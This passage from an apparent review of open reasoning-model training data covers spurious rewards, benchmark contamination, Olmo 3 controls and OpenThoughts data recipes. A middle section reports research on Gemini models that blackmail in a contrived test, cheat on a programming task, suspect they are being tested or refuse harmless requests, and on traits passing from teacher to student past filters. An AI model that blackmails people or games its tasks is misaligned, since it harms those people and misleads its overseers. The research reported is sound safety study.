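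To test whether the Python habit contributed to the gains, they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. They also changed the spurious rewards so that only answers without Python could earn them. The format reward then stopped helping, as expected, but the reward for incorrect answers worked as well on MATH-500 as before. The Python habit therefore explains only part of the gain.

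Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because GRPO uses clipping, and a 2026 revision of their paper gives this explanation more prominence. A random reward is as likely to push a token's probability up as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel out. Suppose that a token has a probability of 0.85 and the clipping range is 0.2. The limits are then 0.68 and 1.02. If the probability drops below 0.68, further pushes down have no effect, but pushes up still do. The upper limit would block pushes up in the same way, but no probability can reach 1.02. This leaves a slight upward bias for tokens that already have a high probability. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, although a few runs still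 did well by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen's pretraining data included problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. These results are strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in the pretraining data. If so, random rewards may simply have made the model more likely to recall answers it had memorised.

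Wu and colleagues tested that idea on problems the model could not have memorised. They used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

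They conclude that contamination was the main cause. Their memorisation test supports this better than the arithmetic experiment, because arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Competition problems require choosing a method, and a habit such as setting up the problem in Python could help with that choice but may help little with an expression that only needs careful calculation. The correct reward in the arithmetic experiment also differed, because it gave partial credit for nearly right answers.

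Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and they report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. They argue that the model's strength matters most, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training on them does it less harm.

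*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It does find agreement that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

Both explanations specific to Qwen are partly claims about its pretraining data. Shao and colleagues suspect that the data included many worked solutions in Python, while Wu and colleagues think it included the benchmark. Both could be true, and a search of the data would show how many Python solutions and how much of the benchmark it contained. Without the data, researchers have to infer its contents from what the model writes.

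### A control with public data

Ai2 designed part of its Olmo 3 release to address this problem. Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data are public. Mid-training is a later stage in which the base model learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In a set of experiments called RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It assembled 13,300 math questions, mostly from earlier open projects such as DAPO, and removed any that overlapped with the base model's training data or with the benchmarks.

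The 7-billion-parameter model improved greatly on AIME 2024 and 2025 when Ai2 trained it with correct rewards. Ai2 then repeated the training with random rewards as a negative control, which should show no effect if the experiment is sound. The scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark. Ai2 takes this as evidence that the model had not memorised the test questions.

The random-reward control is good evidence that Olmo 3's gains came from the correct rewards. It is weaker evidence that the data was clean, because a contaminated model might also fail to respond to random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 models did not respond either, and attributed this to the models' lacking a habit like Qwen's of writing Python. Ai2's direct comparison of the questions with the training data is more convincing evidence that the data was clean, but only a developer with access to that data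 can make it.

Public data also allowed Ai2 to vary the mid-training data, which researchers working with Qwen models can't do. Ai2 ran the same reinforcement learning on two early base models with different mid-training data. One was trained on too little reasoning data before reinforcement learning. Its responses never grew longer during reinforcement learning, and it didn't learn to check its answers or to go back and try another approach. If the mid-training data had been secret, researchers could easily have blamed the algorithm for this failure.

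Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used OLMo 2's public checkpoints to look for the point where random rewards begin to work. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. The test problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorised them.

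| Which checkpoint wrote the responses | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Early mid-training | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more in both cases. This counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation, at least as a complete account, because the two checkpoints learned from the same right and wrong answers. The result also shows that random rewards can help without contamination. Mao and colleagues think that mid-training gives a model abilities it can't yet use reliably, and that further training of almost any kind can bring them out.

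The gains varied a lot between runs. In the top row, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, but its best run gained 66.5 points, going from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The bottom row depends less on a single run, since the later checkpoint's average gain is still about 12 points without its best run. Results this uneven are another reason to be cautious about a negative control, because a small number of runs could miss a real effect.

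In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After training on these prompts with random rewards, a checkpoint from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, its score never went above 23%. The training taught it no mathematics, so the ability must have come from earlier stages.

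Open data lets other people find contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a separate model that answers without long reasoning, contains exact copies of about half the problems in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the increase. They did not test this by retraining the model without the copies, but anyone with enough computing power could.

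Researchers can use models with known contamination to test contamination detectors. Ai2's reports state that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 trained on the practice portion of MATH, so *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) could use them to test a new detector. Researchers can't check a detector's result on Qwen this way, because nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen is contaminated.

### Behaviours that come from the teacher

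The same problem arises when researchers want to know where a model's unwanted behaviour came from. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, published two informal research updates on this question. For one, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team gave pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Gemini's usual SFT but no reinforcement learning, then compared them with the publicly available models.

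The two groups scored similarly on a range of safety measures, including how often they refused harmless requests, cheated on a programming task or suspected that they were being tested. The team had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but did not extend this claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

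In comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader suggested that Google may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case leaving it out would change little. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining alone. The comparison removes only the reinforcement learning, so it can't settle either question.

The second update, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, examines three traits that Gemini had after SFT and Olmo 3 did not. Gemini expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team had found that the obvious remedy, removing SFT examples that show the trait, often works surprisingly badly.

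To find out why, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's public SFT data and changed only which model wrote the responses. The student still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did neither when trained on Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results to Olmo's. The distress, however, decreased with the new prompts whichever model had answered them, so it probably depends on something in Gemini's own SFT data.

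The team then looked for the examples responsible for both traits. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 prompts where a response involved role-play. The result was the same in both cases.

| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Did the student have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
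| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, because the team dropped the prompts | Gemini's | Yes |

A small part of the data was enough to produce the trait, but deleting that part had almost no effect. The team thinks related behaviour in the remaining Gemini responses still produces the trait. Responses from another teacher prevent this, presumably because they show the student what to do instead. The team does not know which features of the remaining data are responsible.

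These are preliminary results from one student model. Olmo 3 may also be harmless in the blackmail test only because it is less capable, since it hardly ever notices the opportunity for blackmail. That objection applies less to the Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others and was the least likely to use it when it did.

### Subliminal learning

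In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an even less visible route, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait writes training examples, and a filter removes any that show the trait. A student model trained on the remaining examples can still acquire the trait, even when the examples are about something unrelated. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial parameters.

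Google DeepMind considered this explanation for the Gemini traits and found evidence against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began from different parameters, but the traits still passed from one to the other. The student was also less confused about dates than its teacher and more inclined to blackmail, so it was not simply copying everything.

Subliminal learning could still matter elsewhere, because developers often use one version of a model to write training data for another. For instance, most of R1's SFT examples came from a descendant of R1's own base model. An outsider can't tell whether a dataset meets the shared-base condition without knowing which model wrote the data and which base model that model came from.

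### What outside safety researchers need to know

A list of datasets is therefore not enough to explain a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's experiment used the same 10,000 prompts each time, so a table of subjects and totals could be identical for a student that blackmails and one that doesn't. Even NVIDIA lists the teacher as "Undisclosed" for many of its datasets. Its keyword filters for nationalistic traces may also be less effective than they appear, if a student can pick up the same leaning from the teacher's other responses.

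Li and colleagues recommend recording the lineage of every example, and the Gemini results support this recommendation. Olmo 3's SFT data mixes responses from two main teachers, and 5% to 7% of the prompts were enough to determine whether the student had a trait. If a single label named both teachers for the whole dataset, a researcher could not use it to tell which of them had answered those prompts.

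When the whole training process is open, outsiders can trace a result to its cause themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compared OLMo 2 before and after its preference training and found that the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests during that stage. The researchers ranked the training pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They then repeated the training after either removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs or swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Both changes reduced harmful responses. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, told Ai2 that with a reproducible pipeline "we didn't have to guess" which part had caused an effect.

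Filtering worked for Goodfire but not for the Gemini traits. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* describes a similar test on Olmo's SFT data that compared removing the most suspicious examples with removing the same number at random. The results were disappointing. So far the only dependable way to tell whether a filter has removed a behaviour is to retrain the model and check, which requires the data and an earlier checkpoint, and only Google has those for Gemini.

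Safety researchers can still test what a model does without knowing why it does it. Google DeepMind measured date confusion by asking models to summarise 800 documents dated 2026, and anyone with access to Gemini could do the same. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the test result matters more than how the model acquired the trait. Behavioural tests also work on models whose developers disclose nothing.

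But a test can only reveal a trait that somebody thought to look for, and few people would think to check whether a model accepts the date as true. If researchers know which teacher generated the data, they can test the teacher first and then look for its peculiarities in the student. A test also can't show how to remove a trait. The Gemini results for dropping prompts and switching teachers would have been hard to guess from the model's answers.

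Testing one model cannot show which others have the same problem. If a trait comes from R1's traces, for example, many of the models trained on those traces may share it, including small ones that nobody has tested for safety. Researchers could find those models from published records of training data sources, except where the record lists the teacher as "Undisclosed".

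## Data recipes tested by experiment on small models

Many open projects have relied on intuition or copied an earlier project when building a reasoning dataset, because proper tests are expensive. OpenThoughts, a collaboration of universities, companies and research institutes, reports running more than 1,000 controlled experiments on data for supervised fine-tuning (Guha, Marten et al., *OpenThoughts*, 2025).

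### Six stages, one change at a time

Guha and colleagues divided the work into six stages. At each stage they built one dataset per option, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset, and kept the option with the best average score before moving to the next stage. They did this separately for mathematics, programming and science questions.

Nearly every dataset had 31,600 examples, about halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. This was large enough to show differences between options and small enough to repeat many times. Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the answers until the last stage, when they compared teacher models. The score was an average over eight benchmarks in the three subjects. They held back four other benchmarks until they had finished the recipe, to check that their choices didn't suit only the first eight.

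| Stage | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question source | 27 for programming, 21 for mathematics, 14 for science | Best programming source 38.8%, worst 21.6% |
| Number of sources | The best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | For programming, 41.3% with two and 36.4% with 16 |
| Question filter | Difficulty ratings, response length, older text classifiers | 4 points better than random choice in mathematics, 6 in programming |
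| Answers per question | 1, 4 or 16, with three ways of handling duplicates | Small differences |
| Answer filter | Checking by a model, removing long paragraphs and others | No clear gain over keeping everything |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B beat R1 by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics |

### Which questions to use

The source of the questions made the largest difference. R1 generated a new answer to every question, even when the source already had one, so the 17-point gap between sources of programming questions came from the questions alone.

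The best sources of training questions would have been hard to predict. One of the two best for programming was a forum for code golf, in which programmers try to solve a problem with the shortest possible program. Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether human or synthetic questions worked better. In mathematics, a model trained on problems written by a language model scored 58.8% on the benchmarks, and one trained on NuminaMath, which people wrote, scored 58.5%.

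Mixing many sources made the results worse. The dataset had a fixed size, so each extra source left less room for examples from better ones. With 16 programming sources, only an eighth of the examples came from the best two.

The best filters selected harder questions. For programming, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty and the team kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, GPT-4.1-mini answered each question and the team kept those with the longest answers. Both methods measure difficulty for a GPT model, which may differ from difficulty for the student model, but they outperformed the classifiers that developers commonly use to filter pretraining text.

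### How 1,975 questions fill a dataset of 31,600

The number of examples in a dataset is the number of questions multiplied by the number of answers per question. If the size is fixed at 31,600, a team that samples more answers needs fewer questions. These are the results for science, after removing exact duplicates:

| Answers per question | Different questions needed | Average score | Score on science benchmarks |
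|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 7,900 | 35.8% | 49.6% |
| 16 | 1,975 | 36.2% | 49.7% |

The standard errors on the averages are about half a point, so 16 answers per question were at least as good as one but not clearly better. The teacher writes 31,600 answers in every case, so using fewer questions doesn't reduce the amount of generation. But it lets a team be much more selective, because with 16 answers per question it needs only the hardest 1,975 questions in its collection. With one answer per question it would need the hardest 31,600, many of which would be easier.

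Sampling several answers per question also makes larger datasets possible. The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, contains 1.2 million question-answer pairs: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. At 16 answers per question, that is 75,000 questions, though somewhat fewer are distinct because the team left duplicates in the programming set. For mathematics, four answers per question had scored best, but the team chose 16, the runner-up, because it was easier to scale up.

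### Why the dataset includes unchecked answers

Most developers discard wrong answers before training, as DeepSeek did for R1. To test this practice, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and sampled 31,600 of those that remained. They compared this sample with 31,600 answers chosen at random.

In mathematics, random choice scored 41.6%. Having a GPT model verify the answers gave 40.0%, and removing answers that were not in English gave 41.1%. Removing answers with long paragraphs gave 38.0%, mostly because the student's programming average fell from 14.9% to 5.7%. DeepSeek had used similar filters for R1, though its limit on paragraph length may have done less harm. Some filters did slightly better than random choice in programming and science, but the gain was not large enough in any subject to justify discarding examples, so the final dataset has no answer filter.

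A long trace may contain useful reasoning even if the final answer is wrong. Filtering out wrong answers can also remove hard questions, since a teacher gets those wrong most often. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them directly.

Whether verifying answers helps also depends on the size of the student. Guha and colleagues took OpenThoughts-114K, an earlier dataset with verified answers, and made an unverified version. The 7-billion-parameter student scored higher with the unverified data (45.0% against 41.9%), but the 32-billion-parameter student scored higher with the verified data (64.5% against 62.1%). A team training a larger model could easily make the wrong choice if it read only the main result.

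### Why QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba, about one-twentieth the size of R1. R1 outscored it by 9 points on a programming benchmark, 8 on the science test GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But students trained on QwQ-32B's traces did better overall than those trained on R1's. One exception was that when QwQ-32B answered the programming questions, the student scored 1.9 points lower on science than when R1 answered them.

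Guha and colleagues do not establish the reason. QwQ-32B and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's wording may have been closer to the student's own. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a way to measure this with little compute. They have each candidate teacher restate a sample of problems, then compute the student's loss on the first 100 tokens of each restatement. A low loss means the student was already likely to produce similar text. When they trained students on different teachers' answers to the same 1,000 mathematics problems, higher losses went with worse results. This supports the explanation that similar wording helps, but comparing R1 and QwQ-32B as teachers for a student from another family, such as Llama, would test it better.

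Jin and colleagues also use the student's loss on the start of a trace to predict how useful the full trace would be. The first 100 tokens give an estimate of the question's difficulty, and the first 1,000 identify traces that would teach the student similar things. The teacher then writes full traces only for the selected questions. According to the paper, 5,000 mathematics examples chosen this way match 89,000 from OpenThoughts with 53 times less computing.

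That comparison is weaker than it sounds because different teachers wrote the two sets of traces. R1 wrote those for the 89,000 examples, which come from the first OpenThoughts dataset, and QwQ-32B wrote the new ones. Guha and colleagues had already found that changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B improves a student, so some of the gain may come from the teacher rather than from how Jin and colleagues chose the questions. Their medical experiment is a fairer test, because every method chose 1,000 examples from the same 23,000 existing traces. The new method beat the best alternative by 1.1 points with a Llama student and roughly matched it with a Qwen student, and it took much less time in both cases. The method seems to save time, but the evidence that it chooses better data is modest.

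### OpenThinker3-7B and its contemporaries

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 1.2 million examples produced OpenThinker3-7B. The table compares it with other mid-2025 models, as tested by Guha and colleagues. Their held-out benchmarks included AIME 2025 and this set of LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | Training method and examples | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average of 12 |
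|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT, 1.2 million | 53.3% | 51.7% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | SFT and reinforcement learning, 3.9 million | 48.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| AceReason 7B | Reinforcement learning, 57,000 | 50.7% | 44.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning, 119,000 | 47.3% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | SFT, 350,000 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 58.9% | 47.2% |
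| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | SFT, 800,000 | 38.0% | 34.5% | 33.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point for OpenThinker3 | 8.0% | 16.3% | 24.6% | 24.0% |

OpenThinker3-7B had the highest average without any reinforcement learning. The counts for AceReason and Skywork-OR1 exclude substantial earlier training, since both models started from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

One of the largest claimed gains is doubtful. Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's distilled model by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, but they scored the DeepSeek model at 33.2%, whereas Hugging Face had measured 52.4%. With Hugging Face's figure, the lead on that test falls to about 1.3 points, and the lead on the 12-benchmark average falls from 12.4 points to about 10.8. The discrepancy does not affect the leads in mathematics and programming.

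The held-back benchmarks mostly confirm the recipe. OpenThinker3-7B also led on problems from a February 2025 high-school mathematics tournament, scoring 42.7% against 33.3% for the next-best model. The exception is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, on which it scored 10.2%, below its starting model's 12.7%.

### When about 1,000 examples are enough

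Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, seem to contradict the case for training on a million examples. Each trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on roughly 1,000 carefully chosen hard problems and got strong results. The s1 model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 95.4% on MATH-500 when trained on R1's traces.

Li and colleagues argue that a few demonstrations can bring out a skill only if the base model already has it. A large model trained on a lot of mathematics may have learned the necessary methods but answer too quickly. A thousand long solutions can teach it to work through a problem, try another approach and check the result, but they can't teach it much mathematics.

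The OpenThoughts results in the table fit this explanation. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of OpenThoughts3.

| Examples | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 24.6% | 15.0% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 84.0% | 45.6% | 34.0% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 89.0% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 43.7% |
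| 1.2 million | 90.0% | 53.7% | 69.0% | 64.5% |

The first 12,000 examples, 1% of the dataset, produced about 70% of the eventual gain on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, but only 35% of the gain on AIME and 16% on LiveCodeBench. A team that tested only on MATH-500 would conclude that a small dataset was nearly as good as a huge one. These shares are approximate because the runs come from different experiments, with settings that changed with the size of the dataset.

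Small sets also need a suitable teacher model, even when the questions are excellent. When Guha and colleagues kept the 1,000 s1 questions but replaced R1's traces with traces from Claude 3.7, the scores fell to 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 87.0% on MATH-500.

The traces have to be long as well. In another experiment, the researchers removed the passages where the model reconsiders its work from 12,000 examples, searching for phrases such as "but wait" to find them. The student's average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. They attribute much of this drop to the loss of self-reflection, but the edit also cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, removing almost all of the reasoning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing reflection from the effect of shortening the traces.

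About 1,000 examples are therefore most likely to be enough for a large base model with a suitable teacher model, in a subject that the base model's earlier training covered well. A small model, several subjects or very hard problems require many more examples.

### From single answers to agents

In June 2026, a group that included many of the same researchers applied the method to agents in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). They ran more than 100 ablations, most of them on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 recorded attempts at tasks. Each training run took 160 GPU-hours. They tested the models on fixing software bugs (100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified) and on two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the easier TBLite.

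Scores on the bug-fixing tasks vary more than those on Terminal-Bench, so a plain average would let bug-fixing decide most comparisons. Raoof and colleagues instead converted each score to a z-score:

z = (score − average of all the options) / standard deviation of all the options

They then averaged the three z-scores. Among the candidate teachers, Kimi K2.5 had a higher plain average than GLM-4.7 (18.6% against 18.2%), but GLM-4.7 had the highest average z-score and became the project's teacher.

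| Choice | Reasoning (OpenThoughts) | Agents (OpenThoughts-Agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions or tasks | 17 points between best and worst for programming | 17 points between best and worst |
| Number of sources | One or two | Two to eight |
| Selecting harder questions | 4 to 6 points better than random | 3 points better than random |
| More answers or attempts per question | No loss at 16 | Gains stopped between 31,600 and 100,000 examples |
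| Filtering answers or attempts | No clear benefit | 3.5 points from dropping short attempts |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B beat the stronger R1 | GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest model, was the worst teacher |

The earlier findings that the source matters and that the strongest model may not be the best teacher also held here. Models trained on outputs from GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 11.9%, while those trained on outputs from GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5 all averaged about 18%. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, which may have left the models trained on GPT-5.3-Codex with less to imitate, but Raoof and colleagues did not test this.

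The evidence for choosing harder tasks is less clear than the table suggests. Selecting the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5 gave an average of 17.4%, compared with 14.1% for random selection. But selecting the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, at 16.0%. If difficulty alone explained the gains, the easiest tasks should have done worse than a random sample.

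Filtering attempts was more useful here than filtering answers had been in OpenThoughts. Dropping attempts with fewer than five turns worked best. But longer attempts contain more text, so the student also got more training. Many reports on data filtering do not control for this, but the researchers did, by building two datasets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 longer attempts and the other with 14,470 attempts chosen at random. The student trained on the longer attempts still scored higher, 18.0% compared with 14.5%.

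### Building 100,000 agent examples

The OpenThoughts rule about repeated sampling reached a limit as the agent dataset grew. One of the four chosen sources, a question-and-answer site for the Tezos cryptocurrency, has only 997 different tasks. If 100,000 examples are split equally among the sources, the teacher has to attempt each Tezos task about 25 times. Performance stopped improving somewhere after 31,600 examples.

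Raoof and colleagues then had a model rewrite the Tezos tasks into more than 21,000 versions, for example by adding constraints. Similar rewriting had not helped in the tests with 10,000 examples, where no method reliably beat the original tasks. At 100,000 examples it did help, and scores began to rise again. The earlier result was valid for 10,000 examples, a size at which the project still had enough different tasks.

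The paper is inconsistent about whether the team added more sources. The introduction says the team responded to diminishing returns by expanding its set of sources. But according to the section on scaling, eight sources were not significantly better than four, 16 were worse, and the team kept four.

The final model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open data. NVIDIA trained its model on 264,000 examples. Both models started from Qwen3-32B, which averaged 22.8%. Most of OpenThinkerAgent's lead over NVIDIA's model came from fixing bugs (54.0% against 41.9%), calling functions correctly (85.9% against 69.1%) and editing code. The two were about equal on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and NVIDIA's was much better on tasks with medical records (62.6% against 47.8%). Raoof and colleagues tested each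 model with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and reported the better score.

### A documented reinforcement-learning run

The agent project also has a reinforcement-learning stage, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model. The appendix gives enough detail to copy most of it: 64 tasks per update with eight attempts each, a 30-minute limit per attempt, the learning rate, the hardware and the exact versions of three code repositories. It also specifies that a timeout earns no reward and that the update ignores attempts that failed because of a network fault, so the model isn't penalised for problems it didn't cause. The main run took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours.

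Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of tasks and held the rest of the run fixed. The best was pymethods2test, a collection of short programming puzzles with automatic tests. It raised the average on the three main benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7%, even though the puzzles don't require searching through files, as real bug-fixing does. After training on it, the model made 31% more tool calls per attempt. Training on a source of freelance-style tasks graded by a language model reduced tool calls by 8%.

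The researchers estimated the noise by comparing three nearly identical runs, whose averages differed by about 2 points. Pymethods2test beat the second-best source by 4.3 points, so its first place is fairly secure. The other seven sources lie within 3.3 points of each other, so their order is much less certain. The researchers also report that the reward in the main run rose from 0.47 to 0.51 and later collapsed to 0.14, a kind of failure that companies usually omit from their reports.

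The table of settings gives the main run's learning rate as 0.000005, but the section on repeated runs describes 0.000005 as a variation from the main run. Anyone repeating the work would have to look for the actual rate in the code or the training log, and the full log is available only on request. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B without SFT hardly helped, raising the model's average only from 2.7% to 3.6%, presumably because so few attempts succeeded.

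### A checklist for reasoning data

Li and colleagues recommend that every release of reasoning data report certain details. The table below lists the main ones and applies them to OpenThoughts3-1.2M.

| Field | What to report | OpenThoughts3-1.2M |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the questions came from, and in what proportions | Five named sources, with totals for each subject |
| Teacher | Which model wrote the traces, and how many per question | QwQ-32B, 16 per question |
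| Filters | What the team removed, and by what rule | GPT-4o-mini's difficulty ratings for programming, and length of GPT-4.1-mini's responses for the rest |
| Verifier | What checked the answers, with its version and known errors | None, so the dataset contains an unknown share of wrong answers |
| Pass rate | How often a named base model solves each question, with the number of attempts, temperature and date | Not part of the recipe, which relies on the GPT-based filters |
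| Contamination | How the team looked for benchmark questions | Two text-matching rules, with measured error rates |
| Lineage | Which earlier models and datasets each example depends on | Sources and teacher named, but QwQ-32B's own training data is not public |

Guha and colleagues document their contamination check better than DeepSeek documents its own. They remove a question if it shares 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark question or is at least 75% similar to one. They tested these rules on 3,092 benchmark questions, some of which they had reworded or reformatted, and 3,000 uncontaminated questions. The rules missed 12 of the benchmark questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the uncontaminated ones.

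The missing pass rate is the most serious gap for anyone training a different student model, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings don't show how hard a question is for that model. The missing verifier matters less for SFT on a small model, but anyone who wants to use the answers as reference answers for reinforcement learning would have to check them first.

### What testing one stage at a time can miss

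Choosing the best option at each stage and never going back is called greedy selection. For one subject, testing every combination of five ways of mixing sources, nine ways of sampling answers and three teachers would take 5 × 9 × 3 = 135 training runs, while testing one stage at a time takes 5 + 9 + 3 = 17. But greedy selection finds the best combination only if the best option at each stage doesn't depend on the choices at the others.

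Guha and colleagues chose the teacher model, QwQ-32B, last. R1 had written the answers in all the experiments on question sources and filters, and different questions might have worked better with QwQ-32B. Retesting the top few sources with QwQ-32B would have shown whether their ranking changed.

Ranking sources individually can also exclude one that would complement the others. In the agent project, a source of tasks in which the model sets up new software projects gave the highest score of all 95 on TBLite, but it came fifth overall and missed the final four. Pymethods2test ranked only 85th of the 95 as a source for SFT, yet it was the best of the eight sources that Raoof and colleagues tested for reinforcement learning. A team that used the SFT ranking to choose reinforcement learning tasks would have excluded it.

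Many of the differences are also small. The standard errors in OpenThoughts reflect repeated tests of a model more than repeated training, so they may understate the uncertainty. The best-scoring of the 27 sources probably benefited from some luck. The gap between the best and worst sources is far too large for luck to explain, but luck may explain a gap of a point or two between closely ranked sources.

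The finished reasoning dataset also works on a model from another family. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 of its examples raised the MATH-500 score from 43.2% to 83.8% and the LiveCodeBench score by 31 points. But both projects chose their recipes almost entirely with Qwen models, so experiments on Llama might have favored different sources, filters or a different teacher.

The CHIMERA experiments suggest that a student model that already reasons well may need entirely different data. The comparisons of teachers, verification and question difficulty are probably worth repeating for a new student, because their results are the most likely to depend on what the student can already do.

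## Fully documented models and training handbooks

The OpenThoughts projects tested the data for individual training stages, starting from models whose training data is secret. A few other projects document a whole model from pretraining to the final checkpoint, and some also explain their decisions in handbooks. Not all of this documentation is equally useful to a team with modest hardware, such as a university group with one or two eight-GPU machines.

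### Olmo 3

Ai2's Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained the base models in three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a last stage on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. It released checkpoints from every stage, the text it used, and the larger pools it selected that text from, so an outsider can try a different selection. For people who can't afford the full runs, it also released smaller samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

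Three kinds of model start from this base. Think reasons at length, Instruct answers directly, and Ai2 used RL-Zero for its random-reward control. Ai2 calls the post-training data Dolci. The Think models go through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, with separate Dolci datasets for each step.

The SFT set for the 7B model has about 2.27 million examples, a third of them mathematics examples from OpenThoughts3. QwQ-32B generated most of the traces for mathematics, programming and precise instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those for chat and safety. Some OpenThoughts3 traces had been cut off at the old limit of 16,000 tokens, so Ai2 regenerated them using QwQ-32B with a limit of 32,000 and dropped any that were still unfinished.

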